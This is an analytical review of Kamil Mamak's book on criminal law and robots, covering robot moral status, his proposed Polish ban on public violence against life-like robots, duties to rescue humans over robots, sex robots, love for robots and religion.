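# Kamil Mamak's "Robotics, AI and Criminal Law: Crimes Against Robots"

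## The book's question and its starting point

Kamil Mamak's *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law* (2024) is a short monograph on when the state should punish people for attacking, damaging or otherwise mistreating robots. Most legal writing about robots and crime is about harm that robots cause, such as whether the programmer, the owner or (conceivably) the car should be held responsible when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. Mamak sets that debate aside. The law already protects robots as property, and he looks to the way people experience robots for a further reason to protect them.

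Mamak is a lawyer and philosopher with doctorates in law (2018) and philosophy (2020), according to *Kamil Mamak*, a profile by the Behaviour in Crisis Lab, a research group in Kraków. When the book came out, he held posts at the University of Helsinki and in the criminal law department of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Routledge published the book on 1 September 2023, with a 2024 copyright date. It is 144 pages long, is free to read online, and uses Polish law as its case study.

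The book has eight chapters. The first defines the key concepts and explains the method, and the second covers the moral status of robots, meaning whether a person can wrong a robot. Chapter 3 covers legal problems that arise because some robots resemble humans. Chapter 4 is about the mistreatment of robots, the subject of Mamak's proposed ban on public violence against them. Chapter 5 is about sex robots, chapter 6 about relationships between people and robots, and chapter 7 about robots and AI in religion. Chapter 8 is about police robots, which Mamak (2022) had already discussed in *How Should the Law Treat Attacks on Police Robots?*.

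### What the law protects already

Criminal lawyers in Poland, as in Germany and much of continental Europe, often begin by asking what value an offence protects. They call this value the protected legal interest, such as life for murder or property for theft. A court can use the concept to identify the victim, and a critic can use it to challenge anyone who proposes a new offence to name the value at stake and show that existing offences leave it unprotected.

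Existing law treats robots as property. Someone who smashes a delivery robot commits the same kind of offence as someone who smashes a parked car, and the victim is the owner. An owner who smashes his own robot damages nobody else's property and, other things being equal, commits no offence. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, describes this in terms of legal personhood, classing robots as legal objects, along with pets and farm animals, and humans and corporations as legal subjects.

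The comparison with animals is useful because it shows that the law can protect property against its own owner, a protection robots lack. Mamak points out in the same article that a farmer may lawfully kill the animals he breeds but can still be punished for cruelty to them.

Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), an essay from an Australian university's magazine, accepts that today's robots feel nothing but finds two gaps in the property explanation. It treats damaging a robot the same as damaging a bicycle, and it cannot explain why people feel uneasy when they watch someone abuse his own robot. The American company Boston Dynamics caused such unease when it released videos of people kicking and shoving its robots. The company owned the machines, so no owner had a complaint, yet some viewers were upset enough to ask the animal-rights organisation PETA to intervene. Unease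 alone is a weak ground for a criminal offence, since plenty of lawful conduct upsets people, so Mamak needs to explain why it should count.

### Four routes to moral status

The most direct account would be that kicking a robot wrongs the robot. Philosophers call the capacity to be on the receiving end of a wrong "moral patiency". In 2022, a year before the book, Mamak sorted the arguments for it into four groups in an article titled *Should violence against robots be banned?* He reached the same verdict on all of them: each could in theory justify a ban on violence against robots, and none is likely to move a legislature soon. (The 2021 article has environmental ethics where virtue ethics later stood. If trees can have moral standing, the thought goes, why not robots?)

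The most widely accepted group of approaches bases moral status on an entity's intrinsic properties, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1964 that the material an entity consists of should make no difference. Mamak observes that commentators rarely dispute that a robot with the right qualities could have rights. But philosophers disagree about which qualities suffice and about what consciousness or intelligence is, and some doubt that anyone should build machines with such qualities. The philosopher David Gunkel complains that the approach merely postpones the discussion. Mamak considers the key problem to be that nobody can reliably tell whether a machine feels pain, since people already struggle to know the inner states of other humans.

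In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher proposes ethical behaviourism as a way around this problem. He argues that a robot can have significant moral status if it performs roughly as other entities with that status do. An observer then needs to know only what the robot does. In his 2021 article, Mamak calls this the most practical response for anyone who believes that qualities matter, but he finds a difficulty in it when human lives are at stake.

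A second line of thought goes back to Immanuel Kant's remarks on animals. Kant held that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him breaches no duty to the dog, but damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs for his duties to other people. His duty about how to treat the dog is therefore indirect, because he owes it to humanity. Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* describes how several ethicists of technology have applied this reasoning to robots that look like people or animals but have no minds. One of them, Kate Darling, used it to propose legal protection for social robots, which companies design to interact with people socially.

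Much here depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people, which Mamak considers uncertain. Blay Whitby, who had also called for limits on how people treat robots, supported the worry by pointing to violent video games. Mamak replies in the 2022 article that many studies have looked for such an effect from games without finding strong evidence of it.

Virtue ethics does not depend on that kind of prediction, because it concerns what a person's cruelty to a robot reveals about their character. Robert Sparrow argues that such cruelty may give others reason to criticise the person even if he or she never goes on to hurt a human or an animal; in his words, "Viciousness towards robots is real viciousness." The argument therefore holds even if studies find no link between cruelty to robots and later harm to humans or animals. But its focus on character makes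 it an awkward basis for a statute, because criminal courts judge acts, and one kick may be poor evidence of a person's character.

Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, hold that people confer moral status on an entity through their social relations with it, so nobody has to establish what a robot is before working out how to treat it. Coeckelbergh's *Towards a social-relational approach* still gives the robot's features a role, but as people experience them, which varies with the person and the setting. This relational view appeals to anyone stuck on the problem of robot pain, but lawmakers would find it hard to apply. One household may treat a machine as a companion while the next treats it as an appliance, and a criminal statute has to cover both. Philosophers have not generally accepted the view either. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026)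 rejects social relationships as the sole basis of moral status and defends cognitive qualities such as rationality and self-awareness instead.

This literature would give a legislator little guidance, because the account with broad support requires qualities that are difficult to show in any robot, while those that could cover present-day robots lack such support. Mamak finds it hard to imagine lawmakers acting while the experts are so divided. He adds an argument from Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec, who had opposed legal responsibility for autonomous machines. They argued that a law that conflicts with folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining what others do by their beliefs and intentions, would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action".

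All of this is a forecast about politics and doesn't refute any of the four positions. Mamak concedes that policymakers sometimes ignore philosophers and could in principle legislate at once. He draws a strategic conclusion from the forecast, which is that a proposal that avoids the dispute over moral status has better prospects than one that depends on winning it.

### How robots appear to people

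Mamak's method fits that strategy. In the introduction, he calls his approach phenomenological, meaning that it concerns how AI and robots appear to humans. Phenomenology is the study of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. A lawyer who takes this approach asks what people perceive and feel when they deal with a robot, and whether any of it involves an interest that criminal law ought to protect. Under an ontological approach, the lawyer would start with the robot's make-up and ask, for example, whether it can suffer.

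Mamak clearly draws on Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, but he differs from them in a way that matters for everything after chapter 2. Relational theorists use human experience of robots to argue that robots have moral status. Mamak can treat the same experience as a fact about people and base a legal protection on it, without deciding whether anyone can wrong a robot. His proposed ban on public violence against robots works this way because it protects public morality.

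The method also explains why he confines the book to robots that have bodies and act in the physical world in social settings. The problems that interest him arise when people meet such machines, and a discussion of AI alone, which need not have a body, would miss them. The word "robot" is hard to define. The 2022 article mentions vacuum cleaners, autonomous vehicles, social media bots and even smartphones as candidates, and Mamak, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) later devoted a whole article, *Robot kingdom*, to the problem. In the 2022 article he argued that, for the regulation he had in mind, appearance rather than internal qualities should decide what counts as a robot. On that test, a crude mechanical dog that whimpers has a better claim to be a robot than a far cleverer program running in a data centre.

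Mamak presents this approach as a complement to ontological concerns. If engineers built a robot that could suffer, its suffering would be a reason to protect it, regardless of how onlookers reacted. But lawyers can work on the phenomenological question now, by studying people. The approach has a weakness, because people's reactions can change. If the public got used to seeing robots kicked, it might stop minding, and the case for protection would weaken. Mamak anticipates something like this in his first chapter, which considers how a change in moral norms might affect the book's conclusions.

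He has since expanded the approach into a larger project, ROBOCRIM, for which the European Research Council granted him 1.5 million euros, according to Radio Kraków's *Czy roboty mogą podlegać odpowiedzialności karnej*. CORDIS's *Rethinking criminal law for a robotic future*, the European Union's description of the project, plans a "phenomenological account" of criminal law as a whole that would also cover harm that robots cause.

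### Robots taken for humans

Chapter 3, "Robots as Humans", applies the approach to robots that resemble humans. Mamak discusses three problems, and in each the interest at stake belongs to a human.

Suppose a man who means to kill his neighbour shoots a figure in the neighbour's armchair, and the figure turns out to be a humanoid robot. Mamak argues that the man may still be guilty of an impossible attempt, meaning one that could not have succeeded because the facts were not as he believed. According to the 2021 article, criminal responsibility depends partly on what a person was thinking at the time, so someone who attacks a robot believing it is human could be sentenced for attempting to attack a human. The robot's appearance matters only because it made the mistake possible, and its destruction remains a question of property.

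Mamak then considers robots that may be part of a human. The argument relies on the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They held that an object outside the skull can belong to a person's mind if it does work that the brain would otherwise do. Their example was a notebook in which a man with Alzheimer's disease keeps what he can no longer remember. Mamak argues that if a robot does such work for someone, whoever attacks the robot also attacks that person, so the owner would be the victim of something more serious than property damage. This argument relies on more disputed philosophy than the first problem does, since the extended mind thesis remains controversial. It also depends less on the robot's appearance, because a plain box could extend a mind as well as an android could.

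Mamak's third problem arises when a person could save a human by sacrificing a robot but hesitates. This may be a crime of omission, the offence of failing to help a human in peril, which he connects with what some call the law of the Good Samaritan.

### Where robots rank below humans

He had worked through that last problem in the 2021 article, which responds to an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues (2019). They gave participants dilemmas in which a group of people faced death or serious injury unless the participant sacrificed a single human, human-like robot or machine-like robot. People who attributed feelings to a robot were less likely to sacrifice it. Mamak calls the results alarming, although answers to imagined cases are a poor guide to what a driver would do with a second to decide.

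Moral theories differ on whether humans should take priority over robots. Kant's account of indirect duties puts humans first, since it gives only humans direct moral status. The relational view probably does too, though Mamak finds it the hardest to interpret on this point. An ethics based on properties favours humans over a robot with the intelligence of an insect, gives no reason to prefer either when the robot is their equal, and might favour a robot that surpassed them, a position Sparrow has defended. Environmental ethicists were not certain that a worker at the Cincinnati Zoo was right to kill a gorilla in 2016 to protect a three-year-old child.

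By contrast, Mamak has almost no doubt about what the law requires. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits the taking of life only in a few situations, such as defending a person against unlawful violence, and saving a non-human entity is not among them. Polish law goes further and compels people to help. Under Article 162 of the Criminal Code, anyone who fails to assist a person in immediate danger of death or grievous bodily harm faces up to three years in prison. The duty lapses if helping would expose the rescuer or another person to the same kind of danger, but not if it would endanger only an object. Mamak imagines a witness who sees someone on fire and has only an expensive coat to put out the flames. The witness has to use the coat, and by the same logic would have to sacrifice an animal or a robot.

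The bystander's liability again depends on what he believes. If he leaves a human in danger to spare what he knows is a robot, he commits the crime. If he mistakes the robot for a human, he does not, because he thinks that helping would endanger another person, but the human in danger may still die. Mamak therefore sees a problem with Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which would have people treat a robot like the entity it mimics. In an emergency, following that advice could defeat the law's purpose of protecting human life.

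Polish law threatens prison for failing to rescue someone, but common-law countries generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, so a bystander there could often hesitate without committing an offence. The ranking of human life above robots is far more widespread than the Polish statute that enforces it, and in the 2021 article Mamak wants to preserve that ranking. He therefore does not let people's responses to robots settle every question. When those responses lead someone to spare a robot at the expense of a human life, he treats them as a hazard that designers should reduce.

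The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had recommended against giving robots a deceptive appearance. Mamak considers a general ban on human-like robots unrealistic, because the urge to build them is too strong, and unjustified, because some would be useful as companions. He proposes instead that people be able to recognise a humanoid robot at first glance and from a distance, perhaps by a light or an object protruding from its head. He also wants robots to signal what they are to other machines, so that an autonomous car choosing between two figures in the road does not mistake a robot for a person. He would allow visible marking to be required only where safety demands it, such as when a robot crosses a street, and he sees no need for it in sex robots, which people use almost entirely in private.

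## Banning public violence against robots

Many people dislike watching someone beat a robot, even when they know the robot feels nothing. In chapter 4, "Mistreatment of robots", Mamak proposes an offence based on this reaction. He argues that public violence against robots conflicts with public morality, and that the state may ban it for the sake of humans, much as it bans drinking or nakedness in public. He had already made this argument and drafted the offence in *Should violence against robots be banned?*.

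### Indecency law as the model

Polish law divides punishable acts into crimes and less serious contraventions, which have their own code. Under Article 140 of that code, anyone who commits an indecent act in public faces detention, restriction of liberty, a fine of up to 1,500 zlotys or a reprimand. Article 141 sets the same penalties, except detention, for indecent words, drawings and notices in public places. A separate 1982 act forbids drinking alcohol in public except in places meant for it.

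Mamak argues that the law restricts swearing, drinking and nudity in public to spare witnesses the discomfort of seeing or hearing them, not because it treats the acts themselves as wrong. People may do all three at home. In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court described an indecent act as one that sharply contradicts accepted norms of behaviour and so causes widespread disapproval and feelings of "disgust, anger, and indignation". Mamak finds a similar concern for public space in the Italian thinker Cesare Beccaria, who in 1764 counted street brawls among the crimes against public peace.

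Mamak then has to show that people react to violence against robots much as they react to indecency. He cites psychological experiments in which people empathised with a robot's apparent pain, and he asks why the media reported the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, when they would not report the destruction of a toaster. Researchers who analysed tweets about hitchBOT concluded that the users thought the vandals were morally corrupt. If the public does react this way, he argues, a legal system that punishes indecency would be more coherent if it punished violence against robots too.

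The comparison raises the question of why Poland would need a new offence. If kicking a robot in the street causes the widespread indignation that the Supreme Court had in mind, a court could presumably already convict the person responsible under Article 140. If the reaction is milder, the comparison with indecency is much weaker. The best argument for a separate provision is probably that people would know in advance what they may not do.

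### The draft provision

The draft in the 2022 article is one sentence long: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment."

"Publicly" refers to physical places, because that is how lawyers generally understand public space. Mamak therefore leaves out violence against virtual robots, at least until the legal concept changes. He also leaves out showing violent footage on a big screen in a public square, although he admits it might upset bystanders too.

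A "life-like" robot is one that looks like a human or an animal, however simple it is inside. Mamak has two reasons for this criterion. People empathise most with robots that resemble living things, so the criterion roughly matches the discomfort that justifies the ban. It is also easy to apply, since a person can see whether the law protects a robot before doing anything to it.

The word "violently" extends the law to conduct that property offences miss, because a kick can be violent without doing significant damage. Mamak adds that the ban covers only intentional violence and does not apply to artistic performances. The draft includes neither limit, so a legislature would have to add them or rely on the courts to infer them. The draft also makes no exception for owners, so the ban would apply to owners who abuse their own robots in public. This fits its purpose, because an onlooker's discomfort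 does not depend on who owns the robot.

The punishment would be a fine or a reprimand, which Mamak calls symbolic. Nobody would go to jail or get a criminal record. Despite the book's subtitle, "Crimes Against Robots", the offence would therefore be a contravention rather than a crime in Polish law. The punishment would also be lighter than under Article 140, which allows detention.

### How it differs from Whitby's and Darling's proposals

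Whitby and Darling called for limits on the abuse of robots before Mamak did, and both worried about where such abuse might lead. Whitby offered his paper as an invitation to discussion, not a finished proposal. Darling, who wanted the law to protect social robots, had seen how reluctant people could be to damage them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* describes a workshop where participants refused to destroy robot toys called Pleos. One man finally took a hatchet to one after Darling threatened to have them all destroyed otherwise.

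Mamak admits that his view has something in common with Darling's, but the two would produce different laws. The worry that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other applies at least as much to a child who beats a robot at home every day as to a stranger who kicks one in the street. Mamak's aim is to protect witnesses, so he would ban only public violence. He also thinks Darling's category would be hard to use in a statute, because an attacker may be unable to tell beforehand whether a machine has a social role, and sometimes a court could determine this only afterwards.

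### Which attacks the ban would cover

Mamak settles several cases himself. A person who kicks a humanoid robot in the street commits the offence even if the robot is unharmed. The same kick at home is lawful, unless it damages a robot that belongs to somebody else. A sophisticated robot that looks like a loaf of bread gets no protection, because few people would feel sorry for it. Insulting a chatbot is no offence either, since a chatbot has no body in a public place. (Insulting a humanoid robot would probably be lawful as well, since an insult is hardly violence, but this is an inference from the wording.)

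Mamak also exempts a performance artist who attacks a humanoid robot in a town square. But a passer-by might find the performance as unpleasant as a real attack, so the exemption needs another justification, such as artistic freedom.

Mamak does not test his draft on these incidents in the article, so the remaining answers here are inferences. ISPR's *Incident of drunk man kicking humanoid robot raises legal questions* (2015) reports the easiest case, in which a man in Japan who was angry with a store clerk kicked a Pepper, a humanoid robot that can read human emotions. The robot moved more slowly afterwards. Prosecutors could charge him with damaging property but not with injury, and the robot-law scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng argued for something in between. If a shop counts as a public place, Mamak's offence would fit the case well, and it would have applied even if the Pepper had been unharmed.

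It is harder to say whether the ban would cover the attack on HitchBOT. The robot was about three feet tall, with a bucket-shaped body and pool noodles for arms, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Two weeks into its trip across the United States, someone left it in a Philadelphia street with its head severed and its arms torn off. A robot with a head and arms is probably life-like enough for the ban. But destroying it was already a property crime, and it is unclear whether anybody saw the attack. If "publicly" requires a witness, or at least the likelihood of one, the ban might not apply. The people who condemned the vandals on Twitter were mostly reacting to news of the attack, and Mamak's ban does not protect people from hearing about such violence afterward.

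Knightscope's K5 security robot causes more trouble for the appearance rule. Mamak introduces his article with a drunk person in California who knocked one down and repeatedly kicked it. Wired's article on the incident was headlined "Of Course Citizens Should Be Allowed to Kick Robots", and Mamak says he will defend the opposite view. Yet Popular Science describes a Knightscope patrol robot as egg-shaped. Such a machine looks like neither a human nor an animal, so on a plain reading the draft would not protect it. A court could stretch "life-like" to include any machine that moves about on its own, but the criterion would then lose the simplicity that makes it appealing.

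The draft would probably also not cover many of the robots that people now meet in the street, such as wheeled delivery robots, most of which look more like a box than an animal. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), the chief executive of Serve Robotics describes the cost of repairing delivery robots that people have kicked or ridden on. Serve calls the police only when the situation is dangerous, so even a broader ban might lead to few cases.

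A machine's sounds, as well as its looks, can make people feel sorry for it. Popular Science reports on experiments by Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, in which people could either shake a robot or do a boring task. They readily shook the robot when it was silent but chose the boring task when it made pitiful sounds. A loaf-shaped robot that cried when kicked might upset bystanders a great deal, but Mamak's criterion would still exclude it.

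### What people think of robot abuse

The proposal depends on a claim about public opinion, which researchers can test. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared reactions to the abuse of a robot with reactions to the same abuse of a human. They used a spoof by the video studio Corridor Digital in which engineers torment a humanoid robot. The studio had filmed a human actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the researchers had two versions of every scene. They cut each version into 16 clips, 14 showing the victim being abused and two showing it fighting back. Excluding people who had seen the video before or thought the clips unrealistic left 127 online participants, 68 of whom saw the robot and 59 the human.

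Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Abuse of the robot scored 2.53 on average and abuse of the human 2.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both averages lie between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". When the excluded participants were included, abuse of the robot looked slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, but the difference was still not significant. Participants were less tolerant of retaliation by the robot (2.99) than by the human (3.74).

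These results support Mamak's claim that people disapprove of violence against human-like robots, but they do not show that people want a law against it. Bartneck and Keijsers did not ask about punishment, and people disapprove of many things they would not want the police to deal with.

A survey of attitudes to robot rights is more relevant to the legal question. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 American internet users about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might have, such as the right to own assets or to speak freely. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average answer was negative for every right except protection from cruel treatment and punishment, which averaged +0.171. A second survey of 164 people, chosen to represent the American population by age, gender and region, produced a similar ranking.

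Mamak takes this as a sign that the public might accept his ban, while calling for more research. The evidence is weak, since +0.171 is barely above neutral. Support was also lower when the question explicitly mentioned a "right" against cruelty. Lima and colleagues suggest that people oppose the cruelty but don't think a right is a reasonable response to it. This partly helps Mamak's case, because his offence gives robots no rights. But answers across the 11 rights did not differ significantly between robots and AI programs, which gives little support to a rule that protects only machines with bodies. Nobody asked the participants whether public cruelty was worse than private cruelty, although his proposal depends on that distinction.

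Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) later studied the role of a robot's appearance in an experiment reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They showed each of 201 participants one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a robot made by the company Unitree. Participants then reported their emotions and answered open questions, while software analysed their facial expressions through a webcam.

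Average anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the Unitree. Guilt followed a similar pattern, at 2.70, 3.46 and 3.15, though the difference between the Unitree and the spider was not significant at the usual threshold. In the written answers, people who had seen the spider tended to discuss property law, and one said it already protected robots. Participants disagreed more sharply about the Unitree. One objected that a toaster that looks human is still a toaster, while others wanted protection like that given to animals, or even "criminal action".

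The experiment supports Mamak's view that reactions depend on how a robot looks. It also complicates his criterion, because a robot spider resembles an animal and would presumably count as life-like, yet it made people less angry than the other robots. However, the attackers did different things in each video, which makes the robots hard to compare. Yang and colleagues also describe the Unitree robot inconsistently, calling it humanoid in their method but four-legged and animal-like in their results. They recommend stronger legal protection for robots with human-like features, but they did not measure how many participants wanted it. Like the 2020 experiment, theirs is mainly evidence that violence against robots makes people uncomfortable.

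### Objections and replies

Mamak argues that public violence against robots may disturb even people who believe that robots cannot suffer, so informing the public may not remove the need for a new offence. He cites a study in which people assigned responsibility and punishment to automated agents while denying that they had mental states, and he infers that people can likewise feel empathy for a robot they know has none. But being willing to punish a machine is very different from feeling sympathy for it. The comments that Yang and colleagues collected are better evidence, because some viewers of the spider video said they felt sad for the robot although they knew it had no feelings.

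Other critics say that the state already punishes too much, and that laws enforcing morality make this worse. Mamak takes the problem seriously, but replies that anyone who rejects his ban on these grounds should also reject the ban on public indecency, and that the offence he proposes would put nobody in jail. The point about jail is fair, but the appeal to consistency works only on people who want to keep the indecency laws. A critic who thinks Poland should stop fining people for swearing could agree that the cases are alike and oppose both offences.

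Mamak also considers why the law should single out robots when spitting and screaming in public also bother people and are not widely prohibited. He answers mostly that violence against robots is a fairly new problem that may grow as robots become more common and more lifelike, so it makes sense to discuss solutions early. That is a good reason for lawyers to take up the subject, but it does not explain why discomfort justifies a ban on kicking robots and not one on spitting. A legislature that applied his reasoning consistently might create many new offences.

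### The moral side effects

Although Mamak defends the ban without relying on the moral status of robots, he expects it to affect their position in two ways, which he calls "moral side effects". If people obey the law, robots will be safer in public places, even though the law exists for the benefit of onlookers. He calls this protection extremely limited but sees it as a starting point for something stronger.

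The ban might also change what people believe. Mamak cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that law and morality influence each other's development. Mamak also refers to the idea that law can change public opinion by promoting a norm that only part of the population accepts so far. His examples include the recognition that the law should prohibit rape within marriage. Most people do not currently believe that robots' own nature entitles them to rights, and Mamak suggests that a law naming robots directly could lead some people to reconsider.

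Mamak concedes that opponents of robot rights could hold this against the proposal. Bryson argues that giving robots moral or legal standing would draw attention away from humans and towards mere tools. Someone who agrees with her has a reason to vote against a law that might make robots seem worthy of that standing, even if its stated purpose is only to keep the streets pleasant. That would revive the dispute Mamak designed the ban to avoid. The danger may be small, though. A law against marital rape is a far graver matter than a fine for kicking a robot, and there is little reason to assume the fine would change minds in the same way.

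## Sex robots, love, religion and the police

Mamak's ban on public violence would protect bystanders, so it would not cover what people do with robots at home, which makes sex robots an awkward subject for him. In the book's fifth chapter, *Sex robots*, he weighs the possible benefits and risks of these machines and discusses the general ban that the Campaign Against Sex Robots wants. He considers childlike robots and robots made for simulated rape separately, because the reasons for banning them could differ from those for banning sex robots in general. On the sexual abuse of humanoid robots, he claims only that provisions protecting public decency may already apply if it happens in public.

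The interest at stake is therefore the same as in chapter 4, and the claim doesn't require a new offence. In Poland, the relevant provision would presumably be Article 140, on indecent acts. That seems right, since a sexual act in a town square is indecent even if the other participant is a machine.

Other Polish offences against morality are harder to apply to robots. Lachowski (2024), in *Criminal Law Assessments of the Exploitation of Prostitution Practised by Humanoid Robots*, examines Article 204 of the Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who induces or helps another person to engage in prostitution for gain, or who profits from it. A brothel offering robots had already opened in Moscow in 2018. Lachowski concludes that profiting from such a business harms morality, the main value that Article 204 protects, but is not a crime under it. A robot that runs on algorithms and cannot suffer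 or freely refuse is not a "person", and Polish criminal law does not allow courts to broaden the word's meaning. Article 140 does not raise this problem because the indecent act need not involve a second person.

The weakness of Mamak's position is that people use sex robots almost entirely in private, as he noted in 2021. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, offers a reason for criminalization that does not depend on witnesses. He assumes that the robot cannot be a moral victim and that the act makes the user neither more nor less likely to do the same to a human. His first premise is legal moralism, the view that criminal law may properly regulate morally wrong conduct even if it harms nobody else. His second is that acts that replicate rape or child sexual abuse with a robot are wrongs of the kind the law may regulate.

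A robot that is not a moral agent cannot consent to anything, so on a literal reading all sex with robots would count as rape. Danaher therefore limits the term to sex with robots that imitate signals of refusal, and concentrates on unmistakable signals. He locates the wrong in the social meaning of the act and in the user's character, so he thinks the argument is more persuasive the more human the robot seems.

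Mamak calls the argument tentative and accepts that other considerations could override it. He also expects evidence about the effects on users to be ambiguous, and suggests this may tip the balance towards criminalization. A critic could draw the opposite conclusion, since people who propose a new crime normally have to show why the state needs it.

A legislature that wanted to ban childlike robots in private homes would need either Danaher's first premise or good evidence that the robots lead to harm. Mamak's argument from public decency provides neither, though his separate treatment of these robots is compatible with both. Bongers (2025), in *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, reports that Carlotta Rigotti, a legal scholar at Leiden, considers the lack of regulation "extremely problematic" because users can have the robots act out a rape.

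### Love and friendship

Chapter 6 is about people who love robots. Mamak set out the argument in an earlier article, using a story about Inga, a woman who has lived with a robot called Otto for 40 years. She eats with it, talks to it and has sex with it. She knows that it has no inner life, but it meets her need for a meaningful relationship, and her friends treat it as her partner and bring it presents. At a gathering in their house, a guest kicks Otto to pieces while Inga screams at him to stop. Nobody can rebuild the robot or recover its data. The police conclude that a 40-year-old robot is scrap metal, and that criminal law does not protect property worth so little.

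Mamak thinks property law would describe the wrong badly even if Otto were expensive, because Inga has lost a relationship. He also sees practical problems. Polish law sets a monetary threshold for some property crimes, and he notes that some shoplifters carry calculators to stay below it. A robot loses value as it ages, while the case for protecting the relationship grows stronger. The owner also usually decides whether to start proceedings, and the owner might be a leasing company with no interest in Inga's feelings.

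Mamak points to rules that already favour family members to show that criminal law can protect a relationship. A witness in Poland may refuse to testify against an immediate family member, even though the purpose of the trial is to find out the truth. If a driver breaks someone's arm in an accident, the state normally prosecutes on its own initiative, but if the victim is the driver's close relative, it prosecutes only at the victim's request. "Immediate family" includes a domestic partner, which the Polish Supreme Court defined in 2016 by emotional, physical and economic ties, without requiring marriage. Mamak also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save only one of two drowning people. Williams held that if one of them is his wife, he should save her because of their marriage.

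Those examples all involve two humans. Mamak needs others to show that the law protects attachments to things without minds, and he finds several:

- Article 196 of the Criminal Code punishes people who offend religious feelings by publicly profaning an object or place of worship. Nobody has to prove in court that a god exists.
- Article 261 protects monuments for what they commemorate, even when the statue itself has no material or artistic value.
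- Article 126 of the Code of Contraventions allows a fine for destroying someone's possession of sentimental value, such as the only picture of their grandparents.

Mamak's draft would punish anyone who destroys a robot that is a person's domestic partner, if that person asks for a prosecution. He specifies no penalty because he mainly wants the law to recognise the act as a public wrong, and he offers the text as a starting point for discussion. The destruction must be irreversible, so kicking Otto without wrecking it would not be enough. The attacker must also know about the relationship. A burglar who smashed Otto without knowing about it would commit a property offence at most, so the new crime would apply mainly to people who knew the couple, such as the guest in the story.

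The draft makes no exception for owners. If a leasing company knew that Inga regarded Otto as her partner but scrapped the robot when the lease ended, it seems the people responsible could be prosecuted at her request. Mamak does not discuss this case, though he cites a proposal by Nick Munn and Dan Weijers that companies should bear some responsibility for the friendships people form with their AI products.

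The rules on testimony and rescue would stay as they are. Inga would gain no right to refuse to testify against Otto, though it is hard to see what use she would have for one, since nobody can put a robot on trial. A right to stop the police from reading Otto's memory might be more useful, but the draft does not include it. Inga also could not lawfully save Otto before a stranger, given the duty to rescue humans that Mamak described in 2021. The comparison with the drowning wife therefore shows only that people attach great moral weight to love, because a lover of a robot could not claim the privilege that Williams gives the husband.

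Chapter 6 discusses both friendship and love with robots, but Mamak calls for legal recognition only of love, because of the meaning it already has in law. The statutory list of immediate family includes domestic partners but not friends. This distinction is convenient for a legislature, but hard to defend if the aim is to protect people from a grave loss. The draft would not protect a widower who had talked to a companion robot every day for ten years without a physical relationship, though he might be as devastated as Inga.

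#### Does love need to be mutual?

One objection is that Inga has no relationship to protect, because love requires reciprocity and Otto feels nothing. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank are sceptical about love between humans and robots. They point out that behaving like a friend does not make someone a friend; otherwise, an actor hired to play a friend would be one. Danaher, however, thinks a robot can fill some of the roles of a friend, and Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests that the content of love could change as robots become part of it.

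Mamak leaves the matter open. He says the law looks at declarations and some objective features of a relationship, without deciding whether the partners really love each other. This is a good answer to anyone who wants courts to investigate true love. But Polish courts look for features of a relationship between two people. The Supreme Court described a domestic partner as being in a relationship with "another person", with emotional, physical and economic ties "between them". Mamak says that Inga and Otto meet all these criteria, and explains that the emotional part concerns only the human, which changes the test considerably. The economic tie is also doubtful, since Otto owns nothing, and in his draft Mamak interprets this element as just living together.

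A legislature could give "domestic partner" a special meaning for this one offence. But that meaning would be quite different from the existing legal category, so the rules about spouses and partners would do little to justify the offence.

The grandparents' picture is a better analogy. A photograph can't return affection, but the law can still treat destroying it as a wrong to the person who treasured it. If Inga's attachment deserves protection on the same basis, the objection about reciprocity is much weaker. But that basis also makes it harder to explain why the offence should be limited to robots, since some people say they love dolls or holograms. Mamak replies that people respond to robots as more than machines, and that love for them may become common enough to matter to society. He cites David Levy's prediction that intimate relationships with robots will be normal by 2050.

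Mamak observes that if Article 126 were in the Criminal Code instead of the Code of Contraventions, one could say that criminal law already protected relations with robots. A simpler reform may therefore be to create a more serious version of that offence for grave losses, worded to cover leased objects. This would protect both Inga and the widower without requiring a court to decide whether a robot was anybody's partner.

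Another objection is that Polish law has no crime of destroying the love between spouses, so creating one for robots would be strange. Mamak answers that attacking a spouse is already a crime because the spouse is a human being, whether or not anyone loves them. For the same reason, he would consider his provision redundant, and even degrading, if robots ever acquired moral status. Otto is property whose importance depends entirely on Inga, and when she dies the law would treat it like any other robot of its make and age.

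### Religion

In the seventh chapter, *Robots, artificial intelligence, and religions*, Mamak describes how existing religions have adopted robots and considers AI as a possible subject of religious movements. He also analyses which acts involving robots or AI may be crimes against freedom of religion. The relevant rules already exist, and they protect the interests of believers. Laboratorium Wolności's *Freedom of religion in Polish law* lists three such crimes in Poland: religious discrimination, interference with religious or funeral rites, and offending religious feelings. Each carries up to two years in prison.

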